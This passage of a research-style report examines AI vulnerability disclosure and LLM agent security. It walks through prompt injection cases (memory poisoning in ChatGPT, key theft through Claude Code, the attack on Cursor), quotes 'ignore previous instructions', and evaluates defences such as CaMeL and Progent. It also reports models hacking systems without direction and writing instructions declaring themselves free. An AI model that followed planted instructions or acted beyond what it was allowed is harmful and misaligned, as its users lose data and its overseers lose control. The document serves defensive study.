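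The CVE Program set out to give CNAs clearer guidance on when AI flaws should get identifiers. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January that its AI working group was drafting this guidance, and by October the group had a draft playbook on unsafe model files and prompt injection (CVE Board, 2025). Like NVIDIA, the group held that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Its members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there is no sign that it has appeared in either form. The revised rules of August 2026 added nothing specific to AI.

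### What vendors accept

A company can refuse to assign an identifier to a flaw and still take the flaw seriously. Anthropic, for example, has paid outsiders to find ways round its models' safeguards. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined which problems 264 AI vendors were willing to receive reports about. They took the vendors from lists by the research firm Gartner, which covered model developers, AI applications and platforms that others build on.

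Of the vendors studied, 96, or 36%, had no apparent way to report a flaw, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran bug bounties, and the rest took reports without paying. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among model developers, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

The study also gives the share of policies that accept each type of flaw, such as 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. These are not shares of all vendors. They cover only the few cases in which a policy named that type of flaw at all:

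| Type of flaw | Named as accepted | Named as excluded | Accepted, as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

At most 10 of the 264 vendors, or about 4%, had policies that explicitly welcomed reports of prompt injection, and about 1% welcomed jailbreaks. More vendors are probably willing to act on such reports. For example, the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had fixed one that let a prompt injection run commands on a user's computer. Piao and colleagues label 39% of vendors "restrictive", but nearly all of these had no reporting channel, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

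Vendors in the table readily accepted flaws that they could describe as a loss of data or control, but were reluctant to accept flaws whose harm lay in what the model said. This pattern is clearer than the percentages. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Meta excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently. OpenAI said that problems with what a model says were not separate flaws that it could fix directly. Vendors have carried over into their bug bounties three of the assumptions behind CVE, namely that a flaw causes a security loss, can be repeated and can be fixed.

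Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for these as for other flaws, nine often paid more and four paid less.

### Counting the AI flaws on the list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of language models to estimate how many CVE records from 2021 to 2025 concern AI. The system picked out roughly 2,000 of about 128,000 records, or 1.57%. Two thirds of these were ordinary flaws in AI software, like the one in PyTorch. The remaining third, about 670 records or 0.52% of the total, involved attacks of the kind that adversarial machine learning studies.

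The smaller figure may be unreliable, because the classifier had to find a rare type of record among a very large number of others. If it had wrongly included just one in 200 of those other records, the count would contain more than 600 errors. The finding that ordinary flaws outnumber attacks on models is probably more reliable than either count, since it matches what the working group and NVIDIA reported from experience.

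CVE records can also name the type of weakness, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). In late 2024, CWE added a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. By November 2026, only 29 CVE records cited it. That is probably a poor count of prompt injection flaws because, according to the entry, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may belong under other types. EchoLeak, which arrived by email, is an indirect prompt injection.

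Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on who decides. One of the 29 records concerns REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. Users could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The security company VulnCheck, acting as the CNA, assigned this flaw a CVE identifier and a medium severity score. Piao and colleagues found that some vendors had explicitly excluded the same behaviour from their bug bounties.

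### Reports designed for AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has found a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. That person has to find five reporting channels and fill in five different forms. The paper compares 12 existing reporting systems, which have between seven and 53 fields. Only three allow anonymous reports. The paper also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

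FLARE-AI is a form for sending one report to many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Their answers determine the later questions. Six fields are compulsory, and recipients' software can read the report automatically. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and MITRE.

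It defines a flaw much more broadly than CVE does. Any violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects counts, so a pharmacy chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose would qualify even if nobody attacked it. This avoids the argument over whether a jailbreak is a security problem. But each recipient still decides which reports deserve attention, so a developer that excludes jailbreaks today could ignore reports of them in the new format.

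FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which protects people who report unfixed flaws. It therefore solves a different problem from Mann and Christey's. It can send a report of a jailbreak to five developers, but it does not give the public a common name for that jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

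### Flaws that AI finds

Since the spring of 2026, the CVE Program has also been under pressure because AI models have become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. These flaws don't raise the question of what counts as a vulnerability, since a memory error in a web browser is the same error whether a person or a model finds it.

The difficulty is the number of CVEs. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers that year. At first, many AI-written reports were wrong. Later ones were mostly valid, but the bad ones were harder to spot.

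People who check reports are now the bottleneck. A public dashboard from Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those, but more than 30,000 were still waiting for review.

The Program responded by letting the companies behind the models assign identifiers themselves. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). OpenAI, already a CNA for its own products, received a similar temporary role for flaws that its models find in other companies' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for an initial six months. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company should propose a fix where feasible.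 The AI company may not assign an identifier if the software's maker is a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the maker and may assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

That last condition means the pilot doesn't change whether jailbreaks can receive CVEs. If one of Anthropic's models found a way to jailbreak one of OpenAI's, the pilot would leave the decision to OpenAI, whose policy excludes jailbreaks.

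## Which weaknesses in LLM agents did the two fields miss?

CWE added a weakness type for prompt injection in late 2024, about two years after the attack got its name. By then people in both fields had written about it at length, and companies were still releasing agents that a stranger's text could take over.

### How prompt injection got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and the model did so. A warning in the prompt that the text might contain tricks did not prevent this.

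Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He took the name from SQL injection because developers who built on GPT-3 joined their own instructions and a user's text into one string, much as careless web programmers join a database command and a visitor's input. Willison hoped that AI companies would let developers send instructions and data separately, as databases already did. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate slots for instructions and input, and that attacks in the input slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time.

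In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after the first post, Willison explained why the attack worried him more than older ones. A user might find a wording he hadn't predicted, however many tests he ran. A defence that stopped 99% of attacks would only delay the attacker, and each new version of the model might respond to prompts differently, so he would have to start again. He quoted another engineer's view that defences against SQL injection correct syntax errors, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax. People had already attacked a real product, a recruitment company's Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to threaten the US president.

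### Text from a third party

In these examples the attacker typed to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues, a team of mostly security researchers in Germany, showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could instead plant text where a model would come across it while working for somebody else. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, could read whatever page the user had open, and it followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see.

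Greshake and colleagues sorted the dangers as a security engineer would, by what an attacker could achieve: data theft, fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated information and loss of service. They expected attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send messages, as in the case of the stranger and the profit forecast. They also expected planted text to persist in a model's memory between sessions and to spread between users like a computer worm. In July 2026 Willison described a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions copied themselves from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot. After 144 days to respond, Microsoft still had no remedy for the whole class of attack.

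The same 2023 paper criticised companies for adding language models to their products faster than they added protection. It also suggested that machine learning researchers might have ignored attacks on these products because the attacks they studied usually involved powerful optimisation methods, whereas here an attacker needed only to write a sentence.

### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

In a December 2025 post, David C observed that many people with web security experience still thought of prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection. The comparison describes the symptom fairly, since text that a developer meant as data ends up acting as a command. In the post's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application.

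But the comparison encourages people to expect a complete fix, like the one that exists for databases. A developer may therefore buy a product marketed as stopping prompt injection, or block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword endlessly. The developer may then connect the model to sensitive tools, believing the problem is solved.

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. The worst outcome is then whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A company that can't accept that outcome may have to do the job without a language model. Logging also helps, because attackers usually have to refine their text, and the failed tool calls can reveal them.

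*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is less ready to give up on separating instructions from data. It lists a provable separation as a research goal, although it predicts that persistent attackers will defeat any version that relies on the model. It also says separation would not be enough, because an agent often needs to follow instructions that it finds. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to use an unfamiliar service wants it to read and follow the documentation, whereas a database never has to choose which of its users' entries to obey.

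### The compiler and the billing file

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The older term, confused deputy, dates from 1988, when Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes.
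2. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the files there.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.
4. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission and let it write over the bills.

The code that wrote the notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, and nobody could have noticed the fault without checking every case in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler had no way to tell the operating system which of them it was acting for.

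Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, but could not give it one for the bills because the customer would not have one.

A reviewer looking for misread input at Tymshare would have found none, because the customer had typed a file name where a file name belonged. The email assistant has the compiler's problem and a second one. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the notes and which wrote the statistics, so they could attach the right authority to each. When a model reads the owner's request and the stranger's email and then calls the sending tool, no line of code records whose instructions the call carries out. David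 C therefore thinks the classic version of the problem can be fixed and this one cannot.

### What an obedient model may do

The two fields' habits left three gaps. Machine learning researchers paid too little attention to what a model could do once it followed instructions from the wrong person. Security staff tended to look for a faulty parser (the code that divides input into commands and data) or a patch, although the model processed commands and data as a single stream. People in both fields usually pictured an outside attacker.

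Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the complaint about permissions most directly in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They wrote that research had largely overlooked agents and concentrated on jailbreaks of isolated models, which often produced information that any search engine would supply. They tested Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer for its user, by setting up a website and Reddit posts about an invented refrigerator. The agent had a credit card number and an address. It entered these details on the website in all ten trials when it arrived through a Reddit post, but the attack failed in all ten trials when the team sent it there directly.

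The model could evidently act cautiously, but whether it did depended on the route it took. Ten trials with one product is a small sample, and newer models resist such attacks better. Still, an agent that couldn't access the card number until its owner approved a purchase would have lost nothing by either route, no matter how incautiously the model acted.

Two surveys give mixed support to the complaint. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, agree that earlier surveys mostly emphasised threats to the model. But they also found 128 papers on agent security up to October 2025, so researchers had not neglected the subject. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classified 116 papers by the part of the agent they studied and by how quickly an attack takes effect. No benchmark among them tested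 attacks that carry over from one session to another. Chu did the classification alone. The survey also mostly left out conference talks and company advisories, where security practitioners often publish, so people may have known more than the papers show.

An attack could carry over from one conversation to another through ChatGPT's memory, which holds notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that a web page could get ChatGPT to save a false note with instructions to pass on everything the user typed from then on. The Mac app then sent it all to an outside server. The theft could begin long after the user had closed the page.

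*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the case by three principles:

- **Tamper resistance.** The memory ought to hold the user's own preferences, and the rest of the system relies on it. Outside text should not be able to change it.
- **Least privilege.** The app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request called for it.
- **Secure information flow.** Private information moved from a trusted place to an untrusted server.

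All three failures were in the system around the model. Better training would have made the false note less likely, but the app would still have sent the conversations to anyone who got a note through.

OpenAI's handling of the reports is more revealing than the flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false notes in ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration that used a planted note to steal conversations. In September OpenAI blocked the route by which the conversations left the app, but web pages could still write to the memory.

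OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty rules probably explain the first reply. TechTarget reported that the rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless a report showed a further effect on security, and a false note by itself looked like content. But by the principle of tamper resistance, the violation was already complete in May, when a stranger could write to a store that the system trusted.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme, for safety, that accepts reports of prompt injection against agents. Staff can move reports between the two programmes. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten tries would not qualify, though an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

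### Looking for a patch

Security practice was much better suited to a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked its user before running most commands, but it ran those on an approved list without asking. Some approved commands could contact outside servers, so text planted in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and send it out without asking the user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* again finds a failure of least privilege, because the agent did not need constant access to all those commands with any arguments. Sending the key to an unknown server was a failure of secure information flow. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it within 11 days, in May and June 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the public record, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

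The process went smoothly because there was a list to correct and a version to install. The record mentions planted text only as a condition that the attacker has to meet. After the update the model could still mistake planted text for an instruction, so the protection lasted only until somebody found another way out. Researchers have since found several. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes flaws in the filter that limits which servers Claude Code can reach. (EchoLeak, the theft from Microsoft's Copilot, was also fixable at the exit and not at the source.)

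Even a perfect detector of planted instructions would have missed an attack from August 2026. Anthropic had just made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. An outside firm had made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none had worked. Later that month, Willison reports, Rehberger found an attack that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. The agent downloaded some files and ran an ordinary program, which picked up a malicious file from among them. A reader objected that the model had not followed any hostile instruction, and Willison agreed that this was not classic prompt injection. In a few runs, the model detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the model's attempt.

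Training models to resist attacks has meanwhile worked better than patches did. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret by email from an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for tests with no successes, the success rate for emails of that kind was probably below 0.05%. Willison, who was pessimistic in 2022, now thinks the laboratories' training is making these attacks much harder, but he still advises against relying on it where a successful attack would do irreversible damage.

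### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven cases, including the memory attack and the Claude Code leak, against five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation are on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, and tamper resistance was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Secure information flow resembles the military rule that secrets may not flow downwards. The last principle, the human weak link, is that designers should allow for people who misread a request for approval, set a policy too loosely or write a bug.

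The table lists each case with the principles it broke. Where a principle appears in only the paper's discussion or only its summary table, the entry shows which one.

| Target | What the attacker could do | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Receive the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow, least privilege (discussion only) |
| Claude Code | Obtain keys from a developer's computer | Least privilege, information flow |
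| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Obtain private emails once the user clicked a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin, a coding agent | Open the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, in a separate attack | Obtain stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor, a code editor | Obtain login details through a planted support ticket | Least privilege, information flow, complete mediation and tamper resistance (both discussion only) |
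| Amp, a coding agent | Change the agent's own settings and run commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Take over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools that use a language model | Control the user's terminal window | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copy personal details from a site where the user had logged in | Information flow, human weak link (table only) |
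| Agents that operate a computer | Run commands supplied by a web page | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

In the paper's discussion, the app in the memory case is over-privileged by default, but the paper's table doesn't mark the case as a failure of least privilege. The discussion is more convincing, since an app that could contact only approved servers would not have delivered the conversations. Least privilege therefore failed in seven of the eleven cases according to the discussion and six according to the table. The discussion and table differ in similar ways over Cursor and Operator. None of these differences weakens the paper's argument, but they make the exact counts uncertain.

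The paper marks information flow in every row, partly because it uses the term too broadly. It defines the principle mainly as keeping secrets from leaking out, but in some cases, such as the exposure of Devin's files, it also counts untrusted instructions getting in. Nearly any prompt injection breaks a rule that covers both directions.

Recent evidence suggests that human approval deserves more attention as a weak link. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and one of the agent's requests for approval was secretly replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, but that interest doesn't easily explain why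 so few developers refused. A security engineer who requires the owner's approval for each outgoing email has to expect that the owner will usually give it.

The eleven cases are not a random sample. Ten come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. The cases are good evidence that principles from the 1970s describe how agents fail, but they can't show how common each failure is. Broad principles also fit most accidents in hindsight. Anthropic had applied least privilege to Claude Code by requiring approval for most commands, and the problem came from the commands that didn't need approval.

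### Agents without an attacker

Kim and colleagues sort attackers into outsiders who plant content, people who can write to the agent directly, and people with access to its internal parts. Every threat in that scheme starts with a person who means harm, and all eleven cases involve such a person too.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an event that fits none of the above. During internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took actions "that no human directed". The UK's AI Security Institute had a milder case in the same month. In 122 test runs, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

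A machine learning researcher would find no hostile input in the prompts from such a test, and a security engineer would learn little by asking who stood to gain from the attack and how much. Separating instructions from outside data also doesn't help when the unwanted text comes from the model. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model in training, while summarising its own work so that it could continue, had added instructions declaring itself free of companies and governments. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour and found such additions extremely rare, but software that screened only outside text would have let them through.

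AI safety researchers, a third community, had foreseen agents like these to some extent. They had written about systems that pursue a goal by unintended means since at least 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Information security also had a suitable mechanism in the reference monitor, which checks a request regardless of what prompted it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses this property to extend its position beyond outside attackers, treating the model itself as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. But threat models mostly did not require developers to put the monitor between an agent and the internet when there was no apparent attacker.

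### Did the divide cause these weaknesses?

Rushed products, ordinary engineering errors and the lack of a known fix could each have produced such weaknesses even if the two fields had been one. SQL injection belonged to a single field and had a complete fix, but knowing about the flaw and its fix did not stop developers from shipping vulnerable software. By David C's account, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches.

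An ordinary error is enough to explain the weakness in Claude Code. Rehberger gave Claude the list of approved commands and asked which ones an attacker could abuse, and it picked out the dangerous ones. A reviewer who read the list with theft in mind would probably have done the same. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar error in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that did not check whether a click came from the user, so another browser extension could fake one.

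At least three more of the eleven cases resulted from mistakes unrelated to language models. DeepSeek's site let text from an uploaded file run as a program in the user's browser, a type of flaw that web developers have known about for decades. Amp could edit the settings meant to restrain it. The command-line tools passed on control codes without checking them. Companies that have never employed a machine learning researcher make such mistakes too. The divide between the two fields might still be to blame if the teams that built these products had no security engineers, but there is no known evidence about the teams.

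The weakness of browsing agents is harder to explain as an oversight, because these agents are built to read unfamiliar pages and act on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that constant requests for confirmation would only burden the user, and that better controls remain an open problem. The companies probably knew of the danger, since Greshake and colleagues had published their warning well before Devin, Operator or Claude Code came out. They could have released agents with fewer powers, and closer contact with security engineers might have persuaded some to do so. But they may equally have understood the risk and preferred the more useful product. Some users make the same choice. The attack on Cursor worked only if a developer had turned off the requests for confirmation.

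The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which explains its case without any reference to the divide between the two fields. The divide does help explain why surveys and threat models offered so little help to anyone planning such a test.

The memory attack is the best evidence that the divide did harm, because OpenAI put a report of it in the wrong one of two categories. The harm seems to have been limited, since Rehberger sent a fuller demonstration a month after the first report, so the misfiling delayed the fix by about a month at most. OpenAI had known about the route by which conversations left the app since April 2023, 17 months before the fix. In December 2023 it closed that route only in the web version, then released new Mac and Android apps with the route still open, although Rehberger had publicly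 warned about it. That looks like haste or poor coordination, though no internal record confirms either.

The misfiling may have done more harm than can be measured from the dates. If OpenAI had treated the first report as a security flaw, it might have protected the memory itself and not just blocked one route for getting data out. It might also have tried and failed, because there was no known method. Tenable's *HackedGPT* later described attacks on ChatGPT with GPT-5 that could expose users' memories and chat histories, but such attacks would be expected whether or not an earlier attempt would have worked.

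## Are the two fields converging on how to secure agents?

By 2026, researchers in both fields were proposing much the same design for agents. It assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so ordinary software outside the model decides whether to allow each action. Narisetty and colleagues list six such systems and describe prompt injection in an agent as an authorisation problem, because the damage comes from the agent's actions rather than its text. The principles come from information security, but some of the people who built these systems were previously known for attacking machine learning models, and much of the evidence consists of attack success rates.

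### The email assistant with an untrusted model

Suppose the owner asks the email assistant to summarize the day's mail, which includes the stranger's planted request for the profit forecast. Least privilege is enough to prevent this theft. A summary needs only a tool that reads today's messages, so the scaffolding can withhold the tools that search the archive and send mail. Least privilege is harder to apply across different requests. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's purpose changes with each new request from its owner. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the agent's permissions then have to change too.

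A monitor also has to check every tool call the agent can still make, by whatever route. An agent that can run shell commands can send an email without calling the mail tool. The operating system would detect a network connection but not that it carried a forecast, and a monitor on the mail tool would detect nothing.

Some requests need private data, outside text and the sending tool together. For these, the developer can add information flow control, which labels each piece of data and passes the labels on to whatever the model derives from it. Suppose the developer adopts one rule: if untrusted text may have influenced a message, the assistant can send it only to an address the owner has written to before, unless the owner approves. The theft then fails as follows:

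1. The software labels the owner's request trusted and the stranger's email untrusted.
2. The model reads both. Nobody can tell which words influenced its output, so the software labels everything it writes from then on untrusted.
3. The model calls the search tool, which the rule allows, and then the sending tool, with the stranger's address.
4. The monitor finds an untrusted label and a new address, so it holds the message and asks the owner.

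Narisetty and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Kenneth Biba's 1970s work on integrity, in which a program that has read low-integrity data may no longer change high-integrity data.

The rule also interrupts legitimate work. Suppose ten new customers ask for a price list and the owner tells the assistant to send it to all of them. Every address comes from an untrusted email, so the owner gets ten approval requests and could easily approve an eleventh that came from the stranger.

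The rule also doesn't prevent harm done through the summary itself, which could describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If the owner pastes the stranger's text into a request, the software will treat it as the owner's words.

### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in March 2025. Tramèr and Carlini had previously spent years breaking published defences. CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of splitting the agent's work between a model that plans but never reads outside text and another that reads outside text but has no tools.

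*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the owner writes, "Send the profit forecast to the accountant whose address is in Maria's last email."

1. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short Python program that fetches Maria's last email, extracts an address, fetches the forecast and sends it.
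2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results as variables that the planning model never sees.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives Maria's email to the reading model, which can return an address but cannot call a tool.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each variable of where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
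5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records against the security policy. If the recipient has no right to read the forecast, the message does not go out.

An instruction to delete the inbox, planted in Maria's email, has no effect because the program contains no such step and the planning model never reads the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. But outside text can still affect the data. The reading model might return a thief's address instead of the accountant's. Only the check in step 5 could then stop the theft, so CaMeL's protection against that attack depends on how well somebody wrote the policy for that check.

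The main test of CaMeL was AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and answering email. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also needed more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

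CaMeL's designers excluded harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary. They also demonstrated two ways information could leak without breaking a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a simple example of such a leak, in which a program reads a secret number and fetches a harmless web page that many times. Anyone who counts the visits learns the number.

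CaMeL reduced performance more in later tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark in which a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. CaMeL worked reasonably well only after the team added a description of every tool's output format.

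The same study found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate. One test used three agents, all running CaMeL. The main agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third treated everything it received from the main agent as its user's own words, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that sent the email.

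Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repaired version. The team switched off all security policies, so the tests didn't measure how well a policy would protect the data.

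### Agents as operating systems

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. An operating system does not rely on its users' good judgement, because its kernel controls what they may do. The agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's requests, should control what the model may do in the same way. Tools correspond to the system calls through which programs request services from the kernel, and the model's prompt corresponds to memory.

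Current agents lack some protections that conventional computers have. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so two programs share only what one explicitly passes to the other. In each of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, every tool's output went into one shared prompt, where it could influence every later step. They suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs. They have no equivalent for the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code, because a language model can't reliably tell data from instructions.

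The four agents were OpenClaw and three similar open-source programs. They run on a user's computer and accept add-ons, called skills, from strangers. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on each agent, through a malicious skill or a message to the agent. They mostly kept the recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
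|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small code base | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxes made the clearest difference. The five attacks that tried to reach protected files, settings or credentials all worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and at most one of them worked on each of the other agents. But every agent let one user extract another user's conversations and would message outsiders for an attacker. These are failures of ordinary isolation and filtering, which operating systems have provided for decades. The test did not measure how often criminals exploit them.

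### Do external defences survive an adaptive attacker?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested external defences on fixed lists of attacks. The same method had made twelve defences look stronger than they were before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. In Progent, a model writes rules for each task about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and an ordinary program enforces them. The rules can loosen during a task if a tool's output seems to justify it, so the attack text presented the malicious step as harmless and already authorised.

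The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did worse, at 2.6%. This is weak evidence for Progent, because the attack's gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. The agent also ran on a small model, and Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle. Progent still clearly hurt performance, reducing the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and increasing the number of model calls per task about 15-fold.

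Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models. Their attacker does not know which defence is in place and learns only whether each planted text worked. Another model then rewrites the text, for six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from zero to 28.0%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan but uses a model to judge suspicious text, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and, on four of the five models, cost the most in completed tasks. Rewording is no help against CaMeL or a similar system called ROPE as long as their policies are correct, because both check where a value came from. (Several of the researchers had also designed ROPE.)

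The fixed attack worked most often on vague requests, where the user left the choice of action to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, it worked on GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time for these requests, compared with between 43% and 64% when the user named the action. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE each kept all of these rates at or below 11%. But for many of the vague requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools, so the agent was safe partly because it could not do what the user had asked.

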